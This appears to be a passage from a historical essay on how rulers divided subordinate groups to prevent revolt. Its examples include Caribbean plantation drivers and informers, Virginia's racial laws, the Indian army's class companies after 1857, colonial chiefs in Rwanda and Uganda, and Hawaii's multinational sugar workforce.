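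Promotion did, however, make a revolt more likely to succeed if the promoted people turned against the planters. In the version of the ten-operator example where only those who walk out get the raise, three promoted operators who will never leave make the other seven less willing to risk a walkout. But if those three commit to leaving, any one of the seven can bring the number to four and stop the plant, so each of the seven should walk out whatever the rest do.

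### The servants who told

Rebels knew that privilege could make people talk. In Charleston in 1822, according to the court's official report, one of Vesey's recruiters warned others not to mention the plot to "those waiting men who receive presents of old coats" from their masters. A house servant named Peter Prioleau did tell his owner. South Carolina rewarded him with his freedom and a yearly pension. (Some historians doubt that the plot was as large as the court believed, or that there was one at all.)

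In Barbados, a house servant revealed a plot in 1675 after she overheard two men talking about it. In Demerara, a servant named Joseph Packwood told his master about the revolt on the morning it began, too late for the government to prevent it.

Many informers were house servants. Starobin suggests this was because they had the least contact with field workers and the most with the owner's family, and because many had learned since childhood to think of themselves as superior. But some house servants joined plots. The Charleston court hanged Vesey together with three men who belonged to the governor of South Carolina, one of them a trusted servant.

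One informer was enough to wreck a planned revolt, so a planter could benefit from promoting ten servants even if nine of them kept quiet or joined the rebels. The rebels needed enough people to revolt, but each person they recruited gave the planters another chance to discover the plan.

### Allies outside the gangs

Planters also gave groups outside the plantation workforce a reason to help control it. In 1739, after years of war, the British made peace with Jamaica's Maroons. The treaty with their leader Cudjoe recognized his people's freedom and gave them 1,500 acres and the right to sell their produce. In return, they had to hand over new runaways, help put down revolts, and let two white men live with them. The planters gave up land they had never managed to hold. The treaty also took away a refuge, so people who rebelled and lost had fewer places to go.

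The Maroons helped put down the revolt of 1760, and one of them, a marksman named Davy, reportedly killed Tacky, a leader of the mostly Akan-speaking rebels. The planter Edward Long still accused the Maroons of collecting rewards for ears cut from rebels whom others had killed. He also complained that some Maroons had refused to march until local gentlemen paid them what the colony owed for earlier captures. The Maroons had some joint leverage, and they used it when the planters most needed their help.

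South Carolina tried to keep Native Americans and Africans hostile to each other, a policy the anthropologist William Willis described in *Divide and Rule* (1963). The colony had a small white population, a large enslaved one, and powerful native nations on its borders. Its officials feared that slaves and native people would join forces. They barred traders from taking slaves into native territory and offered native people rewards for catching runaways. Under a treaty of 1730, the Cherokee were to get a gun and a coat for each runaway they returned. The colony also armed slaves to fight native people in the Yamasee War of 1715.

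Willis's evidence for a deliberate policy is stronger than most of the evidence about mixing Africans, because officials described their own aims. James Glen, a former governor, told his successor in 1758 that the government had always tried to give the Indians an aversion to black people. It is less clear how much the policy achieved. Native nations had their own reasons to return runaways, such as needing British trade goods. Some also sheltered fugitives, most famously the Seminoles in Florida.

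Free people of color often served in colonial militias. In Barbados in 1816, their commander, Colonel Best, praised them for dashing alone into houses full of rebels. Beckles says their leaders had long supported the planters in the hope of winning more rights. In 1817 free people of color gained the right to testify against whites in court, which was a small concession. The island had about 3,000 free people of color and 16,000 whites, so the planters could probably have won without their help, though they wanted it.

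### Poor whites in Virginia

Virginia had a similar problem with poor Europeans. In the seventeenth century, most of its tobacco workers were indentured servants, who worked for several years to pay for their passage. In 1676 Nathaniel Bacon, a rich newcomer who wanted a wider war against native people, led a rebellion against the governor. He burned the capital, Jamestown, and offered freedom to his opponents' servants and slaves. After he died of disease, about 80 black men and 20 white servants were among the last rebels still refusing to give up their arms.

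In the following decades, Virginia's legislators separated these workers by law. In 1680 they set a penalty of thirty lashes for any black person who raised a hand against a Christian. In 1691 they banned marriage between whites and people of other races. In 1705 they gave white servants corn, money and a musket at the end of their terms and forbade masters to whip them naked without a court order. The same code took slaves' livestock and gave the proceeds to the parish poor.

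In *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975), the historian Edmund Morgan argued that racism helped the great planters by separating dangerous poor whites from dangerous slaves with "a screen of racial contempt". Virginia's leaders could then treat small farmers as fellow citizens, because enslaved people did most of the work that might otherwise have caused conflict between rich and poor whites. But Morgan thought planters recognized how useful racism was only gradually, and he explained their switch from servants to slaves mainly by its profitability.

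Theodore Allen thought planters acted more deliberately. In *The Invention of the White Race* (1994–97), he argued that they created the white race as a means of social control after Bacon's Rebellion had shown that European and African workers could fight together. He thought every such society needs a middle group to hold down the people at the bottom. The Caribbean colonies had too few poor whites for this, so free people of color partly filled that role. Virginia had enough poor whites that it could degrade its free black population, and in 1723 it took away their right to vote. Asked to explain this law, Governor Gooch wrote in 1736 that its purpose was to fix "a perpetual brand" on them.

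Critics object that Allen reads a single design into laws that different assemblies passed over many decades, for different reasons. Several of the main steps came before Bacon's Rebellion in 1676, and the 1705 slave code came 29 years after it. In 1640 a Virginia court punished three runaway servants, adding years of service for the two Europeans but making John Punch, an African, serve for life. In 1662 the assembly made slavery pass from mother to child, and in 1667 it ruled that baptism didn't free slaves. The economic historian Russell Menard showed that planters turned to Africans largely because fewer English servants were coming.

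Gooch's letter is good evidence that by the 1720s or 1730s some officials knowingly used race to divide people, but weak evidence of what legislators intended in 1680. Virginia had no later rising in which servants and slaves fought together on the same scale, but this doesn't show that the laws worked, since there were soon far fewer servants to take part.

Planters elsewhere also did little to protect poor whites' jobs. Lockley found that in 1758 Georgia excluded slaves from skilled trades, and that in 1770 Barbados gave whites the sole right to sell goods in the street, but both laws expired. In 1793 white barrel makers in Charleston complained that slaves were undercutting them, and the legislature voted down a bill to help them. Slaveholders earned money by hiring out their enslaved craftsmen, and other whites benefited from the lower prices.

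Many poor whites traded with slaves at night, bought goods they knew were stolen, and sometimes forged passes for runaways. *Divided Loyalties* cites several historians who doubt that race united rich and poor whites even in the decades before the Civil War. But planters didn't need poor whites to be loyal in everything. A man who bought stolen cotton from slaves could still ride with the slave patrol, and the patrol mattered most in a revolt.

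### What made people change sides

Privileges keep people loyal only while they can't expect much more from a successful revolt. The ten operators originally got 3 for an ordinary day, 4 for a successful walkout and 0 for a failed one, so joining made sense if the chance of success was above 75 percent. Promoting an operator to a job worth 3.8 raises that threshold to 95 percent. But if the promoted operator would become a leader after a victory, and values that at 8, the threshold falls to 47.5 percent.

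The revolts of 1816, 1823 and 1831 all followed news that made freedom seem close. *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions*, from Understanding Slavery, notes that the leaders in Barbados and Jamaica knew about the campaign against slavery in England. Many rebels believed that the king or Parliament had already freed them and that the planters were hiding it. Drivers and craftsmen were often the first to hear such news. The drivers' food and clothes were no worse than before, but they were small compared with the freedom that seemed to be on offer.

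In the American Civil War, drivers also responded to their chances of freedom. When Union troops advanced into Louisiana's sugar country in 1863, one planter wrote that the drivers had "proved the worst" of all the people he enslaved. On the Chesnut plantation in South Carolina, farther from the Union army, the drivers had expressed enthusiasm for the Confederacy, but in 1864 they refused to fight for it in return for freedom. Mary Chesnut thought they were "pretty sure of having it anyway".

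It also mattered whether a person had authority that the planter hadn't given him. La Boétie's favorites had only what the tyrant gave them, whereas Sharpe and Quamina were deacons. *Drivers in Revolt* (Omohundro Institute), Browne's colloquium paper on an 1814 conspiracy in Berbice, found that some of the drivers involved also led African "nations" on the plantations. An owner could take away such a man's whip and greatcoat, but his followers would still listen to him.

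Rulers sometimes drove their allies away by refusing them respect or rights. In Saint-Domingue, free people of color owned plantations and slaves and served in the rural police, but white colonists denied them political equality. Some free people of color took up arms to win it in 1790, and the government executed their leader, Vincent Ogé, in 1791. When the slaves revolted later that year, with drivers among their leaders, many free people of color were fighting the whites too. In Grenada, Julien Fédon, a free planter of color who owned slaves, led a revolt against the British in 1795. Jamaica's assembly, by contrast, gave free people of color equal civil rights in 1830, and many of them served in the militia against Sharpe's rebels a year later.

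Jamaica's officials had been less careful with the Maroons. In 1795 magistrates in Montego Bay had two men from Trelawny Town, the largest Maroon settlement, flogged for stealing pigs. The man who whipped them was a slave whom the Maroons had once captured as a runaway. Trelawny Town, which already had complaints about its land, went to war. The Maroons of Accompong sided with the government and kept their land. Those of Trelawny Town surrendered on a promise that they could stay in Jamaica, but the government deported more than 500 of them to Nova Scotia.

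## How did colonial governments divide the soldiers and subjects they relied on?

When Jamaica's militia and Maroons couldn't put down a revolt, the governor could call on British regiments. The British in India had fewer countrymen to fall back on, because Indians made up most of the army. Rand and Wagner (2012), in *Recruiting the 'martial races'*, call British rule there "entirely reliant on local troops". Early in 1857 the Bengal Army, the largest of the East India Company's three armies, had 135,767 Indian soldiers and 24,366 Europeans, according to David (2001) in *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*.

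The Company could easily replace an Indian infantryman, or sepoy, and could even replace a regiment. In 1849 it stopped paying a field allowance to troops in the Punjab, which it had just annexed. Two regiments refused their reduced pay, and in February 1850 a third, the 66th, tried to seize a fort. Sir Charles Napier, the commander-in-chief, disbanded the 66th and gave its place to a battalion of Gurkhas, hillmen from in and around Nepal. Napier had heard that as many as 24 regiments were in a mutinous mood, but no others rose.

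Indian soldiers in the Bengal Army rebelled together in 1857. The revolt began at Meerut, near Delhi, on 10 May, after months of rumors that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat. Within six weeks, 39 of the army's 74 infantry regiments had mutinied, at least in part, or lost their place in the army. The British could not replace so many soldiers at once, and reinforcements took months to arrive.

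### Relatives in half the regiments

The sepoys' joint leverage had grown out of how they recruited. By the early nineteenth century, a man going home on leave usually brought back others from his village and vouched for them. Most recruits came from Oudh, a kingdom on the Ganges plain, and the districts around it. In one battalion raised in 1814–15, 78 percent of the men were Brahmins or Rajputs, the high castes that British officers preferred.

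Lord Elphinstone, the governor of Bombay, thought this had been the main mistake. He wrote in September 1857 that a Bengal sepoy had relatives and correspondents in half the regiments of the army, so that "when one mutinied, the rest followed". Letters between relatives could spread a grievance, and they gave each regiment some reason to believe it wouldn't be alone if it mutinied.

British officials had seen the danger long before. In 1765 Robert Clive recommended recruiting equal numbers of Hindus and Muslims to balance each other, but the Company never managed it. In 1844 Henry Lawrence, an artillery officer, complained of "too much of clanship" among the sepoys. In 1856 he proposed separate regiments for each creed or class, to "quietly oppose class against class, and tribe against tribe". Soldiers already in the ranks resisted such changes. In the 1830s, Brahmins and Rajputs had bullied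 recruits from other groups out of a newly raised battalion. After 1850 each regiment could take up to 200 men from the Punjab, but many commanding officers made no effort to recruit them.

The attempts at dilution may even have helped cause the revolt. A rule of 1856 required all new recruits to serve overseas if ordered, and high-caste men believed that doing so would make them lose their caste. Some historians think the sepoys of Oudh mutinied partly to keep their hold on the army. A ruler who tries to break up a powerful group gives it a reason to act while it still can. David objects that this doesn't explain why many low-caste Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs mutinied too. He thinks pay, promotion and poor officers mattered more, and says only that the high-caste brotherhood made a general mutiny possible.

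Figures from the Bengal infantry suggest that reducing the share of high-caste men in a regiment did little to keep it loyal. The 34th Infantry was one of the first regiments to show disaffection. In March 1857 one of its men, Mangal Pandey, attacked his officers, and his comrades refused to restrain him, though they didn't join him either. The historian Eric Stokes wondered whether the regiment's mixed membership had kept them from joining. High-caste men made up 53 percent of the 34th, compared with 65 percent of the whole Bengal infantry in 1851. But the share was also 53 percent in the six regiments of ordinary Indian infantry that stayed at least partly loyal. The comparison is rough because it sets one regiment against six and the count for the six dates from September 1858.

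Differences between whole armies mattered more. The Company's Madras and Bombay armies recruited largely from other regions and took little part in the revolt. Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas fought for the British. The National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?* suggests these groups feared a return of Mughal rule and had little in common with the high-caste sepoys.

The British came to depend on these new allies and soon worried about them. An official report on the Punjab, printed in The London Gazette in June 1859, praised the Punjab troops who had fought at Delhi but noted that they had begun to show "their consciousness of power". The province's chief commissioner believed mercenary troops would stay faithful only up to a limit. The report treated the makeup of the 58,815-man Punjab force as some reassurance, since the men came from many peoples and some of the Muslims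 had already proved willing to fight the Sikhs.

### What the Peel Commission heard

In July 1858 the British government set up a commission on the Indian army under Jonathan Peel, the secretary of state for war. It heard 47 witnesses and collected written opinions from many others. *Imperialism and the Indian Army* (Stewart, 1947), an anti-imperialist article in *Labour Monthly*, includes some of the frankest passages from this evidence. Lord Ellenborough, a former governor-general, thought "the more nationalities and castes and religions, the more secure we shall be." Sir William Mansfield, the chief of staff, wanted to keep Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs in separate companies and didn't mind "rivalry or even hatred" between them.

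Elphinstone's advice became the most famous: "'Divide et impera' was the old Roman motto and it should be ours." He compared the army he wanted to an iron steamship, which is safer when its hull is divided into compartments. He must have written this minute in May 1858, not May 1859 as Stewart has it, because the commission reported in March 1859 and Elphinstone refers to the revolt as having happened "last year".

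The Punjab Committee, made up of Sir John Lawrence and two senior officers, wanted a large enough European force as the main counterweight and "the counterpoise of Natives against Natives" as the second.

The commission accepted the first of these almost in full. It asked for 80,000 European troops, with no more than two Indian soldiers for every European in Bengal and three in Madras and Bombay. Across India, Indian soldiers had outnumbered Europeans by more than five to one. After the reforms, the ratio stayed at about two to one until 1914. The commission also wanted the artillery to be mainly European, and the government left Indians only a few batteries, mostly of light mountain guns. It posted a European regiment with every two Indian ones, so that no major station was without British troops. Civilians lost their weapons too. *A Wind of Change* (Belmekki, 2008) describes an 1859 act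 that punished anyone with an unlicensed weapon with a fine of 500 rupees and either seven years in prison or corporal punishment.

Whether or not Indians disliked each other, these measures meant that more sepoys would have to mutiny before they could hope to win.

On the second counterweight, the commission recommended an army of different nationalities and castes "mixed promiscuously through each regiment", although Elphinstone and the Punjab Committee had warned against this kind of mixing.

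### Mixing men or keeping them apart

A ruler whose army has four regiments, drawn equally from four communities, can mix the communities within every regiment or give each community its own regiment.

If only one community has a grievance, mixing spreads its men too thinly to take over any regiment. Keeping the communities apart lets the aggrieved men take over one regiment, but leaves the ruler three others to send against it. If all four communities share a grievance, such as pay, mixing is more dangerous, because the men of each regiment know one another and may rise together. With separate regiments, each community has to guess what the other three will do, and the ruler can satisfy one and use it against the rest. Elphinstone worried about a shared grievance, and thought a thoroughly mixed army with a common cause would be a greater danger than the one the British had just faced.

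Mixing groups also becomes less effective at dividing them over time. Sir Syed Ahmed Khan, a Muslim official who supported the British, observed that Hindus and Muslims in the old army had served in the same regiments and come to feel like brothers. The Punjab Committee likewise said that men who served together lost their "corners and angles". Newcomers to Cunyngham's plantation on St Kitts had learned a common language in much the same way.

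Sir Charles Wood, the secretary of state for India, sided with those who wanted regiments to differ from one another. He told the governor of Madras in 1861 that if one regiment mutinied, he wanted the next to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it". But he also favored mixing races and castes within regiments, each of which would recruit from its own district. Sir Hugh Rose, the commander-in-chief, preferred to limit any one group to a quarter of a regiment. In 1862 the government of India settled the matter by using several systems at once, and over the next decades it gradually moved toward separation:

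| How Bengal infantry regiments combined the "classes" (the official word for ethnic and religious groups) | 1862 | 1883 | 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes mixed throughout the regiment | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate company for each class | 16 | 32 | 22 |
| Recruits from the regiment's own district | 11 | – | – |
| One class in the whole regiment | 6 | 12 | 42 |

(The figures for 1862 include four Gurkha regiments outside the numbered line.) The government abolished the fully mixed regiments in 1883 because their commanders kept reporting that the men no longer felt any difference of class or race. The government saw this as a mutiny risk.

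A second commission, under Sir Ashley Eden, had already complained in 1879 that Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and men from Oudh were serving side by side and might develop a common feeling. According to Stewart, it wanted four separate armies that would act in times of unrest "as checks each upon the other". Hansard records a minister telling the House of Commons in 1883 that the commission wanted to replace the three commanders-in-chief with one commander-in-chief and four lieutenant-generals, which would save no money. The government set up four regional commands in 1895. Within ten years, Lord Kitchener reorganized the forces as a single Indian army, mainly to prepare for a war against Russia.

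Keeping each class of soldier in separate companies could stop a mutiny from spreading. In Singapore in 1915, men of the 5th Light Infantry killed several of their officers and dozens of other people. The four companies that mutinied were made up of Muslim Rajputs. Most of the Pathans in the other companies, who were also Muslim, scattered instead of joining them.

That was one of only 20 mutinies in the Indian army between 1858 and 1947, none before 1886. Most were small protests over pay and conditions. But David points out that the army had changed in many other ways. It selected its British officers more carefully, promoted Indians by merit, gave Indian officers more responsibility and issued more comfortable uniforms. Any of these changes could have made mutiny less likely, so it is impossible to say how much separating the classes contributed.

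The government also raised pay selectively. The best-paid Indian cavalry officers could now earn 300 rupees a month, twice the old maximum, and Indian company commanders in the infantry could earn up to 100, up from 67. An ordinary sepoy's basic pay stayed at seven rupees until 1895. His monthly food, fuel and tobacco cost about half of that in 1848 and two thirds in 1875. The sepoys could no longer organize together and did not mutiny over this, but individual men could still choose not to enlist, and by the late 1870s most regiments were short of men. Sir Neville Chamberlain, who commanded the Madras army, blamed the pay.

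### The "martial races"

From the 1880s, British officers increasingly held that only certain Indian peoples were brave enough to fight. They called these people the martial races, and the army's recruiting changed to match. Rand, in *Bravest of the Brave*, gives the changes in the number of infantry battalions:

| Source of recruits | 1862 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Madras | 40 | 11 |
| Bombay | 30 | 18 |
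| Hindustan (the upper Ganges plain) | 28 | 15 |
| Punjab | 28 | 57 |
| Nepal | 5 | 20 |

The British had blamed the disaster of 1857 on recruiting too many men from one part of India, yet under their policy of divide and rule, the Punjab alone supplied nearly half of these battalions by 1914. This concentration was less dangerous than the earlier one in one respect, because Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus from the Punjab generally served in separate companies and were not one network of relatives like the men of Oudh.

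Historians disagree about why the martial-race doctrine caught on. Cynthia Enloe sees it as a convenient way to reward loyal groups and exclude those that had rebelled. 1914-1918-online's *The Concept of “Martial Races”* reports a similar view, that officers used it to keep educated people, especially Bengalis, out of the army. Kaushik Roy emphasizes the fear of a Russian invasion, while Richard Fox emphasizes the biological theories then popular in Britain. A government that hires foreigners to fight can't easily check how hard they are trying, and Miller argues in *Martial races as clubs?* that martial-race recruiting helped to solve this problem.

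Rand gives more weight to office routine. After 1857 the Military Department had to record the ethnic makeup of every regiment each year. Officers began to write about commanding Sikhs or Gurkhas rather than commanding a regiment. In 1874 the commander-in-chief ordered short papers on the characteristics of each group, and by 1890 the army had a recruiting handbook that listed Nepal's most "martial" tribes and clans. The categories seemed more and more natural because the paperwork depended on them.

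Recruits learned to use the categories too. The handbook was partly meant to help officers tell real Gurkhas from other Nepalese posing as Gurkhas. Brahmins had enlisted as Rajputs around 1830, when the army was trying to take fewer Brahmins.

### The sailors of 1946

Barkawi's *Soldiers of Empire* describes the Indian army as a force that the British "divided and ruled down to the company level". By contrast, Hindus, Muslims, Sikhs and Christians lived and worked together in the crews of the Royal Indian Navy, which had grown more than tenfold during the Second World War.

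On 18 February 1946, sailors at a signals school in Bombay refused to eat or work, to protest bad food and their commander's racial insults. Within days, about 20,000 men on more than 70 ships and at shore bases from Karachi to Calcutta had joined them. The strike committee chose a Muslim as president and a Sikh as vice-president, and the ships flew the flags of the Indian National Congress, the Muslim League and the Communist Party together. A year later, Stewart described this as proof that Hindus and Muslims would unite wherever the British did not keep them apart.

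The army's behavior gives him some support. Indian infantrymen in Bombay guarded the sailors' barracks and exchanged fire with the sailors. Airmen had gone on strike a few weeks earlier, and some army signallers did so a few days later, but the infantry, which the British had organized most carefully by class, mostly obeyed orders. However, the men who went on strike were better educated than most infantrymen, worked with radios, and could easily get news from elsewhere. Many had joined for the war and now faced unemployment. These differences could explain the pattern even if separate companies had no effect.

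Class companies also failed to keep soldiers apart after the fall of Singapore in 1942, when thousands of Indian prisoners of war joined the Indian National Army, which fought beside Japan against the British. Many had come from class companies, yet Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs served together in the new force. In 1945 the British chose three of its officers, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Sikh, to stand trial, and the case united much of Indian opinion against the British.

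The sailors' unity was brief and did not spread to the politicians. Leaders of both Congress and the Muslim League urged the sailors to give in, and the strike committee surrendered on 23 February. By August, Hindus and Muslims were killing each other by the thousand in Calcutta. People who shared a mess deck, an employer and a list of complaints could act together even as their communities moved toward partition.

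### Chiefs in Rwanda and Uganda

Colonial governments in Africa also had very few European officials. In the late 1930s, Britain had roughly 400 administrators for about 20 million people in Nigeria. Colonial governments depended on Africans to collect taxes and supply labor, and usually governed through local chiefs, a method called indirect rule.

Belgium took Rwanda from Germany in 1916. The country had a Tutsi king and a largely Tutsi elite, while most people were Hutu. This hierarchy was older than colonial rule, and King Rwabugiri, who died in 1895, had hardened it by imposing labor duties on Hutu farmers. But many districts had separate chiefs for land, cattle and fighting men, and the land chief was often Hutu. A farmer with a harsh chief could appeal to one of the others.

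Between 1926 and 1931, the Belgians merged the three posts and gave nearly all the merged posts to Tutsi. In 1959, 43 of the 45 chiefs and 549 of the 559 subchiefs were Tutsi, though Tutsi made up about one sixth of the population. The chiefs forced people to build roads and grow coffee and had those who fell short whipped. Chiefs who were too gentle risked dismissal. In the 1930s the government counted the population by group and issued identity cards that recorded each person as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa.

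Belgian officials seem to have wanted cheap and obedient administrators more than a divided population. Many also believed a racial theory that the Tutsi were a superior people from the north, born to rule. In 1930 the Catholic bishop Léon Classe warned that removing the Tutsi chiefs would lead to anarchy and an anti-European revolt. He was arguing for keeping intermediaries on Belgium's side, not for stopping Hutu and Tutsi from uniting.

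In Rwanda, the policy united the people at the bottom. In *The Cohesion of Oppression* (1988), the political scientist Catharine Newbury argued that forced labor under Tutsi chiefs gave Hutu from different regions a common grievance and, eventually, a common political identity. Almost every intermediary came from the same small group, and people could easily tell who benefited. Planters in Barbados, by contrast, had chosen drivers from among the field workers, who could therefore see a driver as one of their own.

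When educated Tutsi began to demand independence in the 1950s, the Belgians shifted their support from the Tutsi to the Hutu. After Hutu attacked Tutsi chiefs in November 1959, the Belgian officer in charge replaced more than 300 chiefs and subchiefs with Hutu. The division now served Belgium as a means of divide and rule, though it had grown out of a policy with other aims. The identity cards remained in use after Belgian rule ended, and in 1994 killers at roadblocks used them to pick out Tutsi.

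In Uganda, the British used the kingdom of Buganda, on Lake Victoria, to help them rule its neighbors. Buganda fought on their side against the rival kingdom of Bunyoro in the 1890s and received several of Bunyoro's counties as a reward. The British then sent chiefs from Buganda to govern what remained of Bunyoro, and agents from Buganda to govern much of the east. These men could read, knew how the British wanted an office run, and cost much less than Europeans.

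In 1907 Bunyoro's own chiefs demanded that the Ganda leave and refused to work with them. The British arrested the leading protesters and put the Ganda chiefs back in their posts, but they met some of the protesters' demands by appointing no new ones. Hostility between the kingdoms continued, and in 1964, two years after independence, two of the lost counties voted to return to Bunyoro.

### Design or convenience?

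The evidence that colonial rulers deliberately divided their subjects is strongest for the Indian army. Elphinstone, Mansfield and Wood stated this purpose in writing, and the government abolished mixed regiments because the men in them had grown too close. *‘Divide and Rule’?*, an article on race and military recruitment in late nineteenth-century India, argues that the idea is "substantially correct", even if it may sound like a "nationalist cliché". The article extends the claim well beyond the army, describing the violence of partition as the strategy's final result.

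Rand warns against overstating how coherent the strategy was. In 1862 Rose told Wood that each way of mixing regiments had good arguments for it, and that it might be safest not to insist too rigidly on any of them. For years, the army mostly made do with the regiments it had inherited from the fighting of 1857–58. The advisers who made the frank remarks to the Peel Commission also disagreed about what to do.

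These objections show that the British were unsure how to divide the army, but give little reason to think they didn't want to. Rose and Wood both wanted to prevent another combined mutiny. Outside the army, the evidence for design is weaker. Belgium and Britain chose intermediaries in Rwanda and Uganda because they were cheap, available and, in Rwanda, supposedly of a superior race. These reasons would have applied even if no one had feared a revolt. The same officials could still come to value a division once it existed, and so have a reason to maintain it.

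### Measuring the aftermath

Matthew Lange and Andrew Dawson's *Dividing and Ruling the World?* (2009) tested whether colonial rule left lasting conflict by comparing 160 countries from 1960 to 1999, allowing for other differences between them. It found no uniform effect of colonial rule on civil violence, but a history of British rule was associated with more violence between communities. The comparison can't rule out that Britain took over places that were already more divided.

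In *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Violence in India* (2016), Ajay Verghese compared districts that Britain governed directly with those it left to Indian princes. Jaipur, a former princely state, and Ajmer, a neighboring district under British rule, have similar populations, but Jaipur has had more religious violence and Ajmer more conflict over caste. Verghese found the same pattern more widely. He argues that British officials organized their rule around caste, while princes organized theirs around religion. If he is right, the British deepened caste divisions, but they can't be the main reason why some districts have more fighting between Hindus and Muslims than others.

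Saumitra Jha and Steven Wilkinson found a more direct link between the army and the expulsion of minorities in *Does Combat Experience Foster Organizational Skill?* (2012). During the Second World War, the army sent some battalions to the front and not others, for reasons that had little to do with the soldiers' home districts. Veterans in some districts therefore came home with much more combat experience than those in others. When India was partitioned in 1947, religiously mixed districts with more experienced veterans drove out more of their minorities. Fewer were driven out where the minority's own veterans had seen more combat. Jha and Wilkinson think combat taught men to organize a group under pressure, and that they used this skill at home either to attack neighboring communities or to protect their own.

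## How did Hawaii's sugar planters divide their workers, and why did it fail in 1946?

The history of Hawaii's sugar plantations is easier to interpret than a comparison between colonies, which differ in many ways at once. For decades the same few companies grew the same crop and tried to keep their workers divided by nationality. They defeated large strikes in 1909 and 1920, but in 1946 a union with members of every nationality shut down 33 of the 34 plantations and won.

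### Workers from four continents

Native Hawaiians were the first plantation workers. *History of Labor in Hawai‘i*, from the University of Hawaii, says they held the first recorded strike in 1841, staying out for eight days but failing to win 25 cents a day. By mid-century, after decades of foreign diseases, only about a quarter of the native population was left, and planters began to import workers. About 46,000 people came from China between 1850 and 1900, and more than 80,000 from Japan. Smaller groups came from Portugal, Puerto Rico, Korea, Spain, Norway and elsewhere. Until 1900, when Hawaii became a US territory, courts could jail contract workers who refused to work.

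The planters could easily replace one field hand, but they depended on ships to bring new workers. Francis March Hatch, a former foreign minister of Hawaii, warned the US secretary of state in 1906 that the plantations would suffer if the government shut out Japanese laborers (*Letter from Francis March Hatch to Elihu Root*).

From early on, planters hoped that the nationalities would compete. In 1852 William Lee, the president of their agricultural society, advised them to keep Chinese laborers apart from Hawaiians. He thought the Hawaiian was "naturally jealous of the coolie and ambitious to outdo him". Lee wanted people to work harder, but later advice was about guarding against strikes. In 1894, when the Japanese were the largest group, planters complained in their journal that Japanese workers often struck or deserted, and that this had taught them the importance of having "a percentage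 of their laborers of other nationalities". The historian Ronald Takaki quotes plantation managers who recommended keeping "a variety of laborers" to "prevent any concerted action in case of strikes". A US labor commissioner reported in 1902 that a year of monthly arrivals from Puerto Rico had made the Japanese "much more reasonable".

This is much better evidence of deliberate mixing than historians have found for most Caribbean plantations, because Hawaii's planters wrote down what they wanted and then did it. They also had other reasons for mixing workers. After an 1876 treaty let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free, American sugar producers and white workers pressed the planters to stop hiring Chinese workers, which is partly why the planters turned to Portugal for workers.

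American immigration law later took away most of the planters' control over the mix of nationalities they hired. It excluded Chinese laborers from 1900, and an agreement with Japan in 1907–08 stopped Japanese laborers from coming. In *No Whites, No Asians* (1999), the sociologist Moon-Kie Jung points out that this left the Philippines as the only large source of new workers.

### Pay, rank and housing

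In 1909 a Japanese field worker earned $18 for a 26-day month. Portuguese and Puerto Rican workers doing the same kind of work got $22.50 and lived in single-family cottages.

Portuguese workers also had the best chance of promotion to luna, or field overseer. According to Jung, 42 percent of the sugar industry's haole employees held low supervisory jobs in 1920, along with 20 percent of the Portuguese, 1.3 percent of the Japanese and 0.3 percent of the Filipinos. (*Haole*, the Hawaiian word for white people, didn't include the Portuguese in Hawaii.) Haole managers kept the Portuguese out of the higher posts. Jung thinks this gave Portuguese workers a strong reason to avoid strikes, because above all they wanted haoles to accept them as equals.

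The planters paid more than they needed to for some of their workers. In 1886 they paid $112 to bring over a Portuguese worker and about $66 for a Japanese one, and they brought whole Portuguese families. Jung argues that a wish to divide workers can explain why planters ranked them, but not why they put the Portuguese above the Japanese. He attributes that order to the planters' belief that Europeans were closer to them. Belgian officials in Rwanda favored the Tutsi for similar reasons.

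Workers lived in camps grouped by country of origin, as Duus (1999) describes in *The Japanese Conspiracy*. They wore numbered metal tags because their bosses found their names unfamiliar. Keeping workers apart by language gave a great deal of power to anyone who could translate. At Olaa, a plantation on the island of Hawaii, nearly all dealings between the company and its Japanese workers went through one salaried interpreter, Juzaburo Sakamaki. He handled everything from wage bargaining to advances on fertilizer, and also ran the post office. His family lived in a large two-story house with running water, while some laborers' families lived in a single room.

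### The Japanese strike alone

By 1909 the Japanese made up about 70 percent of the plantation workforce. Motoyuki Negoro, a young law graduate, attacked the unequal wages in a Japanese newspaper, the *Nippu Jiji*. In January more than 1,000 laborers met in Honolulu and passed a resolution calling for higher pay, according to Civil Beat's *Oahu’s First Island-Wide Plantation Strike Ended In Failure* (2024). Their new Higher Wage Association asked to meet with the Hawaiian Sugar Planters' Association. The planters refused to deal with it and forbade individual managers to make their own agreements.

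The strike began on May 8 with 1,500 workers at Aiea, on Oahu, and grew to about 7,000. The association told Japanese workers on the other islands to stay at work and send money. This was a sensible answer to the collective action problem, since workers who weren't striking still paid part of the cost, but it also kept the other islands producing sugar. More than 60 plantation owners agreed to share the strike's losses, so stopping one island, or most of it, was not enough to reach the threshold.

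The planters evicted the Japanese strikers, some with 24 hours' notice, and about 5,000 people took refuge in Honolulu. The planters replaced them with Hawaiians, Chinese, Koreans and Portuguese at $1.50 a day (Discover Nikkei, *The Great Japanese Strike of 1909*). The strikers had been earning about 69 cents and were asking for about 87. The planters could afford to pay the replacements far more than the strikers were asking for because they only had to do it until the strike ended.

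The Japanese community was also divided. The consul general told the strikers to go back to work, and a rival newspaper, the *Hawaii Shimpo*, sided with the planters. Police repeatedly arrested the association's leaders, and after a striker stabbed the *Shimpo*'s editor, prosecutors charged the leaders with conspiracy. The strikers gave up after about three months. Within months of the strike, the planters raised Japanese pay to $22, giving the workers most of what they had asked for without recognizing a union. Japanese workers who had never struck could benefit too.

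### Two unions strike side by side

The planters then recruited heavily in the Philippines. By 1919 the Japanese share of the workforce had fallen to 55 percent, and Filipinos made up 23 percent. No group could now claim to speak for nearly all the workers, but the planters could not rely on Filipinos to break strikes. Both groups had the same complaint, that wages had barely risen during the First World War while prices soared.

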